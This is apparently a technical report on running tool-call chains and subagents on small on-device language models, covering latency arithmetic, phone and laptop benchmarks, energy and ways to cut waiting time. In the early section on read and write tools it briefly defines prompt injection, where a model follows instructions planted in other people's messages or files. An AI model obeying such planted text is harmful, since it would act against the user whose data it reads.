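# Tool-Call Chains and Subagents on Small On-Device Models: When Speed Makes a Local Model Useful

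## What a small model with tools does on a phone or desktop

An on-device model is a language model that runs on the user's own phone, laptop or desktop instead of in a data centre. These machines have little memory to spare, so the models are small. Those in this report have roughly 0.3 to 12 billion parameters (the learned numbers, or weights, that make up a model). A small model holds fewer facts than a large remote one and reasons less well, but it can still produce a tool call, which is a structured output that names a function and its arguments. Ordinary software then executes the function, which might search a calendar or send a message. Often one call depends on the result of an earlier one, and such a sequence is called a tool-call chain, or cascade.

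### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user says to a phone: "Tell Ana I will be late for our next meeting." Nothing in the model's weights says when the meeting is or how to reach Ana. The harness, the software around the model, closes that gap. It writes the prompt, runs the tool calls and returns the results as more text. The first prompt holds some standing rules, the user's sentence, the time, and a schema for each tool, meaning a description of what the tool does and which arguments it takes. A schema can be very short:

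```
send_message(to: phone number, text: words to send)
Sends a text message to one person, after the user confirms.
```

With two more tools, one for events and one for contacts, the request could run like this:

| Pass | New text in the prompt | Model's output | What the harness does or returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rules, schemas, the request, "Monday 13:40" | `find_events(person="Ana", after="13:40", limit=1)` | Budget review, 14:00, with Ana Duarte |
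| 2 | The first call and the event | `find_contact(name="Ana Duarte")` | Ana Duarte, mobile 555-0142 |
| 3 | The second call and the number | `send_message(to="555-0142", text="Hi Ana, I'm running late for our 2 pm budget review.")` | Shows the draft; the user confirms; message sent |
| 4 | The third call and "sent" | "I've told Ana you'll be late for the 2 pm review." | Displays the sentence and stops |

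Each prompt contains all of the previous one plus the new text. This is the agent loop, and it ends when the model's output contains no tool call. Drafting the message takes no separate step, because the model writes the draft as an argument of the third call.

The contact search has to wait for the calendar event, because the user may know three Anas and only the event shows which one is meant. *Tandem* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes the same dependence in an agent that operates phone apps by reading the screen and choosing the next tap. Each action determines the next screen, so the model's passes cannot overlap.

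The event and contact searches are read tools, which only fetch information, while the message tool is a write tool, which changes something. A mistaken search wastes a second or two, but a mistaken message has already reached Ana's phone. The model's personal context is whatever the harness lets it see of the user's messages, mail, calendar, files, photos and screen contents. Other people wrote much of that text, so there is a risk of prompt injection, in which the model follows text in the data as if it were the user's instruction.

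Longer requests may need to be split among subagents, which are separate model sessions that each have their own context and tools, do one part of the task and report back. *CAMPHOR* (Fu, Anantha and Cheng, 2025) describes such a system for phone assistants. In one example, a user wants the cheapest flights to Barcelona next month, a calendar entry, and a note to "my travel buddy". An orchestrator, the model instance that plans the task and assigns its parts, first has one subagent fetch the phone's location and another find out who the travel buddy is. A third then produces the calls that complete the task. Subagents can all run on the same model. In *CAMPHOR*, they share one set of weights with the orchestrator and differ in their prompts.

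### What happens inside each pass

Each pass through the loop has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the input tokens (words or pieces of words) before producing any output, and the processor can work on many of them at once. In decode, the model generates the output tokens, normally one at a time.

On a large server, prefill adds little to the wait. *Held While Waiting* (2026) timed 3,549 steps of agents that called remote models with 5,000 to 10,000 input tokens per step, and found that the wait depended on the length of the answer, not the length of the conversation. Each extra output token added a little over 19 milliseconds. On a phone, prefill can take as long as decode. Chen and colleagues profiled a 4-billion-parameter model on a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Elite chip and a cooling fan, using prompts that averaged 648 tokens and answers of about 14. Prefill took 0.58 seconds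 of a 1.31-second step, and decode took 0.54. Usable throughput, the number of output tokens divided by the total time the model takes, was about 11 tokens per second, although decode alone ran at about 26. Advertised speeds are usually decode speeds, so they overstate how fast a device runs an agent that reads a lot and writes little.

In Ana's case, most of the second prompt repeats the first. The KV cache stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the unchanged beginning of a prompt, which in principle leaves only the event to process. But reuse stops at the first token that differs, so a harness that updates the current time at the top of the prompt on every pass loses nearly all the benefit. In the phone agent of *Tandem*, consecutive prompts first differ about 360 to 400 tokens in, where the list of recent actions changes, and the model has to reprocess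 everything after that point.

Quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits, makes such models small enough to fit. *TinyAgent* (2024), a Berkeley project that built an assistant for Apple's MacBook, cut a 7-billion-parameter model from 14.5 to 4.37 gigabytes by reducing each weight from 16 bits to 4. Accuracy did not fall, but the team had trained the model further while simulating the lower precision, and conversion without that training might not do as well. Smaller weights also speed up decode, because the processor has to fetch them from memory for each new token. In the phone measurements above, this meant fetching 2.9 gigabytes per token even at 4 bits.

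### Why tools suit a small model

Much of a large model's size goes into memorising facts about the world, and *TinyAgent* starts from the observation that a specialised assistant may not need them. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025; also presented as *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*) proves that a model's parameter count limits how many facts it can store in its weights, while a model that looks facts up has no such limit. The theorem concerns recall and doesn't guarantee that a small model will look up the right thing.

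For personal requests, the argument is stronger than the theorem, because no model of any size has Ana's number in its weights. The tools supply the facts, and the model mostly has to select, copy and combine them. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA, argues more generally that an agent's prompts and context restrict its model to a narrow part of what it can do, so a small model tuned for those prompts would suffice. The paper also presents the opposing view that a large model of the same generation understands language better in general and will therefore do better on the narrow task too. Both views can be true, since the larger model may understand a personal request better, but not by enough for anyone to notice.

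According to *TinyAgent*, the model has to decide which functions to call, with which arguments, and in what order. In the project's first trials, untuned models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters failed at all three, producing wrong functions, invented names, wrong dependencies and inconsistent syntax. In the example, the model also has to understand that "our next meeting" means the next one with Ana, which may not be the next one in the calendar. It has to copy a phone number exactly, and to stop and ask if the search returns nobody or two people. Constrained decoding, which restricts generation to outputs that fit a given format or schema, prevents syntax errors but not a call to a wrong number such as 555-0124, which fits the schema as well as the right one does.

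Some requests will be too hard for a small model, whatever tools it has. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) recommends small models as the default for agents, but larger ones for complex multi-step reasoning, safety-critical judgement and the synthesis of very long texts. Passing a request to a larger model is called escalation.

### Reasons to run locally, and the price

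The main reason to run the model locally is that the user's data is already on the device. An assistant needs contacts, installed apps and past activity to make sense of what people ask, and a local model can use them without uploading them. Fu and colleagues add that private cloud services commonly avoid storing anything about the user, so they cannot keep a KV cache from one turn of a dialogue to the next. A local model also works without a connection. *On-Device Function Calling in Google AI Edge Gallery* (Zheng, Ferev and Law, 2026) shows a 270-million-parameter model, FunctionGemma, creating calendar entries and switching on the flashlight with the phone offline.

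A local model also removes the fee for remote calls. *Octopus v2* (2024), which describes an early on-device model for Android functions, estimated that a remote call of about 1,000 tokens cost roughly one US cent at the GPT-4 prices of the time. That price is out of date, but a remote model still adds a charge on every pass of the agent's loop.

Avoiding network delay, the last of the usual reasons to run a model locally, is a weaker reason than it looks. A remote model needs a network round trip at every step, because the tools are on the phone. But Chen and colleagues measured 44 to 66 milliseconds per output token on their phone, depending on the software, compared with the roughly 19 that *Held While Waiting* found for remote models. A 100-token answer would take the phone four to seven seconds to write and the server about two. That difference would normally outweigh the time saved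 on round trips.

The first constraint is memory, which a local model shares with the user's browser and other apps. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) found that an open model in the 20-billion-parameter class, built the usual way, used about 15 gibibytes on a MacBook Pro.

Battery drain has turned out less severe than an early estimate suggested. *Octopus v2* assumed that a model uses 0.1 joules per token for each billion parameters, so a 7-billion-parameter model would drain an iPhone's battery after about 71 calls. At that rate, one step of the phone agent in *Tandem* would use about 265 joules, but the measured figures imply about 10. The idle drain is more surprising. With the screen off, keeping the model loaded raised the phone's power draw from 0.25 to 0.76 watts, and over five minutes that increase used as much energy as 12 to 15 steps of work.

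Weaker reasoning is the drawback of small models that engineering has reduced least. Simon reports that Apple's guide for developers advises against using its on-device model for basic maths, code or logical reasoning.

### When speed helps

A chat reply only has to keep up with the reader. Liquid AI, in *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026), gives 30 tokens per second for its 2.6-billion-parameter model on a phone, which is faster than most people read. In a tool-call chain, the user reads only the last line and has to wait for every step before it. The training and test requests in *CAMPHOR* take about ten model passes each on average. At the 1.3 to 2 seconds per pass that *Tandem* reports, such a request would take 14 to 20 seconds, plus the time the apps themselves need. The model accounts for most of the total, at least when the agent works through the screen. *PastForward*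 (2026) found that prefill and decode took 77% of the time in each step on a Galaxy S26 Ultra.

So faster inference should make longer chains bearable, and it could also leave time for a second search or a check before the message goes out. But speed alone may not make the model useful. Chen and colleagues cut the time per text step by more than a quarter on 510 recorded steps held out of training. The model chose the correct action in 265 of them, the same number as with the slower software.

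A model that is good at one kind of tool use may be bad at another. Liquid AI's model scores 78 on ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, but under 6 on a benchmark of agent tasks in banking. No other model in the comparison scored higher on the banking benchmark, including one with 9.7 billion parameters. One user commented under the announcement that the model had received badly formatted data from a tool and presented it as fact. This is only one anecdote, but it describes the failure that matters most in a chain, because the next step builds on the bad result.

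A capability threshold is the per-step reliability below which more speed does not make a model useful for a task. Where is that threshold for a given task, and which models are above it? When does speed make a weak model useful rather than only producing errors sooner?

### From single calls to phone assistants

On-device tool calling took shape in 2024 with single calls. *Octopus* (Chen, Li and Ma, 2025), which first circulated in April 2024, describes training small models to call software functions. *Octopus v2* followed the same month with a 2-billion-parameter model that completed an Android function call in 1.1 to 1.7 seconds on an ordinary phone. *TinyAgent* handled requests that needed several calls, using 16 Mac functions for apps such as mail, contacts and calendar. Its model wrote the whole plan at once, with placeholders for later results, so it could not change the plan after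 seeing what a search returned. *CAMPHOR* fed results back between steps. In May 2025, *On-device small language models with multimodality, RAG, and Function Calling* (Sherwood, Chan and colleagues, 2025) announced a Google library that did the harness's basic jobs for any Android developer: registering functions, parsing the model's response and making the calls. By August 2026, Liquid AI was training its small model inside finished harnesses such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent.

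In late 2026, the systems most people will encounter come from companies that make phone operating systems. Apple's iOS 27 brought a rebuilt Siri that can use personal context and take actions inside apps. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, valued that access highly but thought the models behind it were subpar. Google's Gemini Nano 4 arrived on the Pixel 11 series and Samsung's newest folding phones, according to Li (2026) in *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones*. In November, Thirumalai (2026) announced in *Gemini Intelligence* that Google's assistant features of the same name were reaching the Pixel 10 and a Motorola phone. Developers who prefer open models can choose among Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and LFM2.5. Apple's larger on-device model has 20 billion parameters, of which only 1 to 4 billion are active for a given request. Apple still lists agentic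 tool use and complex reasoning as work for its most capable server model.

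## How long a chain of tool calls takes

Because the steps of a tool-call chain cannot overlap, the chain takes as long as all of them added together:

```
chain time = sum over all steps of
      new input tokens / prefill speed
    + output tokens / decode speed
    + tool time
```

New input tokens are those the KV cache does not yet cover. If the harness keeps no cache, the whole prompt counts as new at every step.

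### A worked example

A hypothetical chain of eight steps starts with a 2,000-token prompt containing rules, tool schemas and the request. Each later step adds 300 tokens of earlier calls and tool results. The model writes 60 tokens per step, and each tool takes 0.1 seconds to run. These proportions are realistic for a small model. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (Yemets, Yaroshevych and colleagues, 2026) used prompts averaging 1,776 tokens and answers of about 54 to 62 tokens to represent local chat and tool use.

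With a cache, the model processes 2,000 + 7 × 300 = 4,100 input tokens. Without one, it processes 2,000, then 2,300, and so on up to 4,100, for a total of 24,400. In both cases it writes 480 tokens.

| Cache | Prefill and decode speed (tokens/s) | Prefill | Decode | Tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 500 and 20 | 8.2 s | 24.0 s | 0.8 s | 33.0 s |
| Yes | 5,000 and 200 | 0.8 s | 2.4 s | 0.8 s | 4.0 s |
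| No | 500 and 20 | 48.8 s | 24.0 s | 0.8 s | 73.6 s |
| No | 5,000 and 200 | 4.9 s | 2.4 s | 0.8 s | 8.1 s |

Prefill takes the most time unless the harness reuses the cache, in which case decode does, so the best part to speed up depends on the harness as much as on the chip. Making only decode ten times faster would shorten the cached chain from 33 to about 11 seconds, but the uncached chain only from 74 to 52. Yemets and colleagues found that reusing the cache between turns of a conversation on a Mac cut the wait by 33% at the third turn and 57% at the ninth. The saving in this example is in the same range, at 55% over eight steps.

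Published findings seem to disagree about whether prefill or decode dominates. *lm-Meter* (2025), which timed models on phones, found that prefill was the main bottleneck. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) reports that decode took 91 to 98.6% of model time for agents on a serving system, and *MNN-AECS* (2025) reports that decode used 16 to 26 times as much energy as prefill on a Xiaomi 15 Pro phone. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how much new input the models processed and how much output they generated. The agents on the serving system reused a growing cache, so they had little new input to process. In the *MNN-AECS* conversations, answers were about 3.5 times as long as prompts, whereas the model in the example reads more than eight new tokens for each one it writes, even with a cache. Phones also have much less arithmetic capacity than servers, which makes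 prefill relatively slow.

Tool calls take up a fifth of the total time in the fast chain and very little of it in the slow one. A tenth of a second per call is plausible for a calendar lookup on the device but too optimistic for anything on the web. *SPORK* (2026) reports a median of 1.19 seconds for the tools in a web-browsing benchmark, with the slowest 5% of calls taking 70 seconds or more. If every tool in the example took 1.19 seconds, the cached chain would take about 42 seconds at the slow speeds and 13 at the fast ones, so a model ten times as fast would make the chain only about three times as fast. With a big enough model, even slow tools add little to the total time. *ToolSpec* (2026) found that writing the calls took up to 96% of the total time for a server-sized model with 72 billion parameters, while tool time stayed nearly constant across model sizes.

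### Arithmetic limits prefill, memory limits decode

A model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight to process a token, so a 3-billion-parameter model needs about 6 billion operations per token. In prefill, the processor can fetch a block of weights from memory and apply it to hundreds of tokens before fetching the next block. This spreads the fetching time over many tokens, so the speed of prefill depends mainly on how fast the processor does arithmetic. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured the peak speed of the processors in a Xiaomi 15 phone. Its graphics processor (GPU) reached 4.2 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, which is enough to prefill about 700 tokens per second with a model of this size, but the phone reached 307 with Llama 3.2 3B.

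Decode cannot share the fetching in this way. The second output token depends on the first, so the processor has to go through all the weights again for each token. This gives a ceiling:

```
decode speed ≈ at most memory bandwidth / bytes of weights read per token
```

At 4 bits each, 3 billion weights occupy 1.5 gigabytes, all of which must be read from main memory to generate each token. The Xiaomi 15's CPU and GPU can read about 57 to 60 gigabytes per second, and 60 would allow at most 40 tokens per second. With Llama 3.2 3B, Cai and colleagues measured 27 tokens per second on that phone's CPU and about 30 on two newer phones. The Xiaomi 15's GPU reached 25 tokens per second, which requires less than 4% of its arithmetic capacity, so a GPU with more arithmetic capacity and the same memory would barely decode faster.

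The ceiling on generation speed falls as the context grows, because the model reads the KV cache as well as the weights for every token. Yemets and colleagues calculate that the cache of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, takes 144 mebibytes at 1,024 tokens and 4,608 mebibytes at 32,768 tokens. The weights take about 2 gigabytes at 4 bits, so at the longer context the model would read more than twice as much cache as weights. On a phone with 60 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, that lowers the ceiling from 30 tokens per second to about 9. LFM2.5-2.6B, which uses full attention in only 8 of its 30 blocks, needs only 512 mebibytes of cache at 32,768 tokens.

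Storing weights in fewer bits raises the maximum decode speed, but actual speed rises less. On a Mac with an M2 Pro chip, Qwen3-4B decoded at 21.0 tokens per second with 16-bit weights and 56.7 with 4-bit weights, a gain of 2.7 times where the bandwidth formula predicts four. A likely reason, given in *Profiling Large Language Model Inference on Apple Silicon* (2025), is that the chip has to unpack compressed weights before using them. At low precision, this work can make arithmetic a tighter limit than memory bandwidth, even in decode.

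Phones also have a neural processing unit (NPU), a processor built for the large matrix multiplications that make up prefill. Manufacturers advertise its speed in trillions of operations per second, but that number is a poor guide to decode speed. On a Xiaomi 17, Llama 3.2 3B prefilled at 616 tokens per second on the NPU and 120 on the CPU, but decoded at 8.9 on the NPU and 30 on the CPU. In tests by Cai and colleagues, the NPU read main memory at only about 40 gigabytes per second. A decode step also consists of about 533 small operations, and passing one from the CPU to the NPU and back takes 20 to 30 microseconds, which can add more than 10 milliseconds per token.

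### Burst speeds on phones and laptops

Cai and colleagues measured burst speeds. They cooled each phone's battery to below 28°C, turned the screen off, put the phone in airplane mode and used short workloads of 256 tokens. None of the phones overheated. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested both burst and sustained speed by having an iPhone 16 Pro write the same long essay 20 times with one-second pauses. The table applies the formula for the eight-step chain to speeds from the two studies, assuming that the cache works and each tool takes 0.1 seconds. All the models use 4-bit weights.

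| Phone and model | Processor | Prefill (tokens/s) | Decode (tokens/s) | Estimated chain time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi 17, Qwen2.5 1.5B | CPU | 417 | 52 | 20 s |
| Xiaomi 17, Llama 3.2 3B | CPU | 120 | 30 | 51 s |
| Xiaomi 17, Llama 3.2 3B | NPU | 616 | 8.9 | 61 s |
| Xiaomi 17, Llama 3.2 3B | NPU for prefill, CPU for decode (hypothetical) | 616 | 30 | 24 s |
| Xiaomi 17, Qwen2.5 7B | CPU | 85 | 13 | 87 s |
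| iPhone 16 Pro, Qwen2.5 1.5B, at its fastest | GPU | 1,027 | 40 | 17 s |
| iPhone 16 Pro, Qwen2.5 1.5B, hot | GPU | 506 | 24 | 29 s |

These estimates are probably optimistic, since both studies used prompts of about 256 tokens and speeds fall as the context grows. The fourth row also assumes that moving the cache between the two processors takes no time. Still, the table shows that a single speed can be misleading, since the chain takes longer on the NPU than on the CPU even though the NPU is five times as fast at prefill.

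*CORE* (2025) ran Qwen2.5 7B on a Xiaomi 15 Pro phone, where the model's computation took about 140 seconds per multi-step task in an app. The same model took about 32 seconds per task on an RTX 4090D, a desktop graphics card.

Software settings can affect prompt processing speed more than the choice of phone does. Tummalapalli and colleagues measured a prefill time of 91 seconds for a 258-token prompt on a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra, or less than 3 tokens per second. Cai and colleagues measured 142 tokens per second on a Xiaomi 14 with the same model, the same type of GPU and the same inference framework. The slow result came largely from a setting that split the prompt into small chunks to keep the phone cool, and Tummalapalli and colleagues warn against treating it as the limit of the hardware.

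Prefill speed depends on the model as well as the phone. According to the Android Developers Blog (2025), Google's Gemini Nano prefilled text at 510 tokens per second on the Pixel 9 Pro, and a newer version of the model reached 940 on the Pixel 10 Pro. The older version reached only 610 on the Pixel 10 Pro, so most of the improvement came from the new version.

Laptops are faster, mainly because they have faster memory. In *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B*, Liquid AI reports that its 2.6-billion-parameter model decodes 220 tokens per second on Apple's M5 Max and 113 on AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395. In tests by Tummalapalli and colleagues, a gaming laptop with an RTX 4050 sustained 132 tokens per second with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, even on battery power.

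Liquid AI's *No Cloud, No Waiting* measures the time per call, which is what matters to the user. On a laptop with an M4 Max chip, a 24-billion-parameter model that uses about 2 billion parameters per token took 385 milliseconds on average to choose among 67 tools. The schemas for that many tools make a long prompt, so the average presumably depends on having them already cached. The model occupied 14.5 gigabytes, far more than a phone could spare. Despite the fast calls, it finished only 26% of the multi-step chains in the same test.

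Benchmarks are beginning to include both prompt processing and decoding. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference* measures the total time an iPhone 18 Pro takes to process a 1,024-token prompt and write a 256-token reply. This is more informative than decode speed alone, but the test has only four prompt tokens per reply token, and a tool-call chain usually has far more.

### Heat, energy and memory over a longer session

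The iPhone 16 Pro started at 40.5 tokens per second, and most of its slowdown had happened by the third essay, after less than a minute of writing. By the last four runs it had settled at 23.7 tokens per second, 41% below its peak. A single short chain would therefore finish at close to the starting speed, while a user who keeps the agent busy would soon get the slower speed. The Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed less, from about 12 tokens per second to about 10, but it ran with the screen off and settings chosen to avoid overheating. The laptop slowed only slightly, staying between 129 and 139 tokens per second. Tummalapalli and colleagues tested only one unit of each device and one prompt, so the figures may not hold for other phones of the same model.

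Newer phones may hold their speed better. Apple claims that the iPhone 17 Pro's vapour chamber, which spreads heat away from the chip, gives up to 40% better sustained performance than the previous generation, according to *iPhone 17 Pro's leaked A19 Pro benchmarks reveal incredible performance* (Tom's Guide). That figure is for performance in general, and Apple names local language models as only one of the uses that would benefit.

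Energy use splits into the same two phases. With Llama 3.2 3B on the Xiaomi 17's CPU, Cai and colleagues measured about 0.05 joules per input token and 0.29 per output token. At those rates, the eight-step chain would use about 360 joules, or roughly half a percent of a 5,000-milliampere-hour battery. Most of that would go to prefill, which took only 0.013 joules per token on the NPU. Running prefill there would bring the total below 200 joules. These figures cover the chip but not the screen.

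Running the processor at full speed also wastes energy. Cai and colleagues found that lowering the CPU's clock frequency roughly halved the energy a 1-billion-parameter model used for decode and reduced its speed by about 13%. Whether the slowdown is acceptable depends on whether someone is waiting for the answer.

Larger models use more time and energy. In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) had eight models write summaries of at most 100 tokens on a Galaxy S25 Ultra. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, used about 50 joules per summary, and the largest, with 9 billion, used over 300. The researchers judged models of up to about 3 billion parameters fast enough for interactive use. Those with 8 and 9 billion took well over 10 seconds per answer, and a chain of tool calls would repeat that wait at every step.

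On a laptop, agents use much more energy than these short answers do, especially when they fail. *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested web-search agents on a MacBook with an M1 Max chip and 64 gigabytes of memory. On questions that required several documents, a 1.7-billion-parameter model took 37 seconds on average, and a 30-billion-parameter model that uses about 3 billion parameters at a time took 61 seconds. The larger model used 352 milliwatt-hours per failed question, so ten failures would consume 3.5 to 7% of a typical laptop battery. The smaller model used 98 milliwatt-hours per failed question but answered only 21% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the larger model.

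Coding tasks were even more demanding, averaging more than eight minutes with a coding version of the 30-billion-parameter model. Failed attempts ran about twice as long as successful ones. During one ten-minute task, the GPU repeatedly drew more than 40 watts and reached nearly 95°C. Power peaked during prefill, while decode drew less power for longer.

Memory usually determines first whether a model runs at all, and then how fast it runs. Ehsani and colleagues ran all eight of their models on a flagship phone, but *lm-Meter* left out an 8-billion-parameter model on one of its devices because it did not fit in memory. A chain of tool calls also uses more memory as it gets longer. By the end of the eight-step example, the cache of a model like Qwen3-4B would take up almost 600 mebibytes on top of the weights.

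### The same model at two speeds

Most speed comparisons change both the model and the hardware. *tok/s Is the Most Deceptive Performance Metric in Agentic Scenarios*, a developer's log of coding work published in September 2026, compares one model on two sets of hardware. The developer normally ran Qwen 3.8 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on a workstation at home, then connected the same coding tools to the same model hosted by Cerebras, which builds unusually fast AI chips and rents out models running on them. Cerebras advertised about 1,500 tokens per second.

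| Median, except where noted | Local workstation | Cerebras |
|---|---|---|
| Decode speed | 157 tokens/s | 1,040 tokens/s |
| Time to first token | 1.01 s | 0.89 s |
| Usable throughput | 102 tokens/s | 357 tokens/s |
| Context length | 92,127 tokens | 54,357 tokens |
| Number of generations measured | 11,108 | 28 |
| Approximate cost per hour of use | $0.09 (electricity) | $29 |

Decode was 6.6 times as fast on Cerebras as on the workstation, but usable throughput was only 3.5 times as high. The log counts reasoning tokens as output and excludes tool time, so the gap comes from the wait for the first token, which was almost the same on both systems. Because decode was so much faster on Cerebras, this wait took up 55% of the median generation there, compared with 27% on the workstation. The developer attributes the wait to prefill, although on a remote service it would also include network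 time and any queueing.

Some generations on the workstation were much slower than the median. In the slowest tenth of local generations, the first token took 27 seconds or more, and usable throughput fell below 12 tokens per second. Contexts reached 243,000 tokens, and processing one that long from scratch would explain such a wait.

The fast session also ended early. The agent finished each turn in a second or two and immediately sent the next request with the whole history attached, so the context grew from 11,000 to 99,000 tokens in 65 seconds. In that time the agent sent about 865,000 tokens, almost twice the 450,000 per minute the developer's subscription allowed, and Cerebras refused further requests. Most of these tokens were repeats that the server had cached and didn't need to process again, but they still counted towards the limit.

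The developer used Cerebras for a little over three minutes in total and paid $1.57, nearly all of it for input, without finishing the coding task. The developer estimates that the same work would have taken 11 minutes on the workstation and used 1.7 cents' worth of electricity.

The log ends with a formula for choosing a model:

```
usable = (intelligence ≥ threshold) × usable throughput
         × context lifespan × cost × reliability
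```

Context lifespan is how long a session can continue before it hits a limit. The formula is more a checklist than a calculation, because it has no units and "cost" would have to mean low cost, or a more expensive model would score higher. Its useful idea is the first factor, a capability threshold that is either one or zero, so the other factors matter only for a model above it. The developer places the 27-billion-parameter model above the threshold for everyday coding, based on experience rather than a test, but still prefers the largest remote models for hard tasks that last hours.

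These results all come from one person's coding, on a machine that draws 500 watts and runs a model too big for any phone. There were only 28 generations on Cerebras, and their shorter contexts probably exaggerated its speed advantage. The rate limit was specific to one subscription, and a customer on a higher tier might not have hit it. The gap between decode speed and usable throughput is the more reliable result, and Chen and colleagues found a similar gap on their phone.

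### How long people will wait

Designers have long used three rough thresholds for response times. A response within 0.1 seconds feels immediate, a delay of up to about 1 second doesn't interrupt the user's train of thought, and after about 10 seconds attention wanders. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested whether these thresholds hold for language models. They asked 240 people to complete writing and advice tasks with a chat assistant whose first word appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds.

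About 27% of the participants noticed a delay at 2 seconds, 66% at 9 and 82% at 20. The delay did not change how many requests they sent, but those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers less thoughtful than those who waited longer. Many took the pause as a sign that the assistant was thinking. Complaints were few, though frustration and doubts about whether the system was working became more common at 20 seconds.

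People tolerate less delay in conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 54 people talked to virtual characters that replied at different speeds. Of these people, 57% liked the version with a 1.5-second delay best, and 61% disliked the one with a 6.5-second delay. Longer delays also made the characters seem less competent.

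Neither experiment closely matches a tool-call chain. Tan and colleagues delayed only the first word, and people could start reading while the rest of the answer streamed at 25 tokens per second. During a chain, users have nothing to read unless the harness displays its progress. Someone who has asked a phone to send a message also has less reason to value deliberation than someone who has asked for career advice.

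For such errands, the user will probably compare the assistant with doing the job by hand. If the prompts in the request to Ana were the size of those in the example, its four passes would take about 18 seconds at 500 prefill and 20 decode tokens per second. Many people could open the calendar and type the message themselves in that time. At ten times both speeds, the request would take about 2 seconds, and asking the phone would clearly be quicker. A chain that sorts a month of receipts can take minutes at either speed and still save the user time, if it runs in the background and doesn't drain the battery.

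## Methods that shorten the wait

Developers can reduce each term of the chain-time formula separately. The harness can give the model less text to process, the model can produce its calls in fewer passes, and tools can run in parallel with each other or while the user is still speaking. To speed up decoding, Apple designed its larger on-device model to use only some of its weights at a time.

### Less text to read

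Tool schemas take up much of the first prompt. In *Efficient On-Device Agents via Adaptive Context Management*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2025) worked with a 3-billion-parameter model whose schemas averaged 3,246 tokens. They first used a script to remove formatting and metadata the model doesn't need to make a call, leaving 2,120 tokens. They then reduced this to 347 tokens by showing the model only a name and a short description for each tool. Once the model picks a tool, the harness adds that tool's full schema and the model fills in the arguments. On the CPU of a Samsung Galaxy S25, the first output token arrived about five times sooner than with the original schemas, and the initial KV cache shrank from about 177 to 55 megabytes.

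A harness with a working cache processes the schemas only once per session, so this saving doesn't repeat at every step. Each tool the model picks also adds its full schema as new input. The training examples offered 10 to 14 tools at a time, which suggests about 175 tokens per schema. A chain would therefore have to use around ten different tools before it had read as many tokens as it would with all the schemas loaded up front.

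The other source of input is the history of calls and results. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh replace it with running notes. After each exchange, the model writes down what may matter later, such as exact values, finished steps and errors, and the harness discards the rest. The model writes these notes using an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes its behaviour. New notes always go at the end, because rewriting earlier ones would lose the cache. Over 25 turns of tool use, the notes added 100 to 200 tokens, while the full history grew to about 5,000.

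The notes save memory more than time. On the Galaxy S25, a history of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens would need 500 megabytes to 1 gigabyte of cache. But a full history also grows only at the end, so a harness that caches it doesn't have to process it again. Writing the notes takes an extra 1.31 seconds per turn. Doing this after every step of the eight-step example would add about 10 seconds to a 33-second chain. In a conversation, the harness could write the notes while the user reads the reply.

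A shorter context can also make a small model more accurate. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh ran 406 simulated tasks with tools absent from the model's training, and scored its choice of tools but not the arguments it passed to them. On tasks with several tools and a simulated user who offered little information, the F1 score, which penalises both missed and needless calls, was 0.51 with the full history and 0.69 with notes. Using notes and loading schemas on demand raised it to 0.73. With the full history, the model sometimes repeated a failed call even though the error message was still in its context.

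The result was worse on ToolAlpaca, an independent set of tasks with more arguments per call and details such as ticket numbers. The agent made 90% of the required calls with the full history, 72% with notes, and 58% with notes and schemas on demand. Some of that loss occurs because a tool that the model overlooks in the short list never gets its full schema. Personal data is full of exact details like ticket numbers, so an assistant that keeps only notes would need a way to look up the original.

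Saving the cache between sessions avoids this loss. Google's LiteRT-LM, the software that runs its Gemma models on phones, can write the KV cache to storage and reload it later. In the eight-step example, processing the 2,000-token opening prompt takes 4 of the 33 seconds. With a model like Qwen3-4B, the cache for that prompt would occupy about 280 mebibytes. *Lever* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that phone flash storage typically delivers about 5 gigabytes per second. At that speed, loading the cache could take less than a tenth of a second. The harness can reuse only the part of the prompt that stays the same between requests, such as the rules and schemas.

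On the newest phones, reading may no longer be the main delay. Google reports that Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest model in its family, prefills 3,808 tokens per second and decodes 52 on the GPU of a Galaxy S26 Ultra. At those speeds the eight-step chain would take about 11 seconds, including 9 for writing and 1 for reading. On the same phone's CPU, prefill runs at 557 tokens per second and the chain would take about 18 seconds.

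### Fewer passes to write a call

Much of a tool call is predictable. The brackets and quotation marks follow from the format, and the argument names come from the schema. Only the function name and argument values require a decision. *SimpleTool* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2026) trained models to skip the predictable part and write the rest in parallel.

They added 17 special tokens to the model's vocabulary. One of them means "write the function name", another "write the first argument", and so on up to the sixth. The harness processes the prompt once and then starts a separate stream of output for each of these tokens. All the streams share the prompt's KV cache. A stream for an argument that the function lacks ends at once, and ordinary software assembles the pieces into a call. The waiting time becomes:

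```
call time ≈ prefill time + tokens in the longest stream × time per token
```

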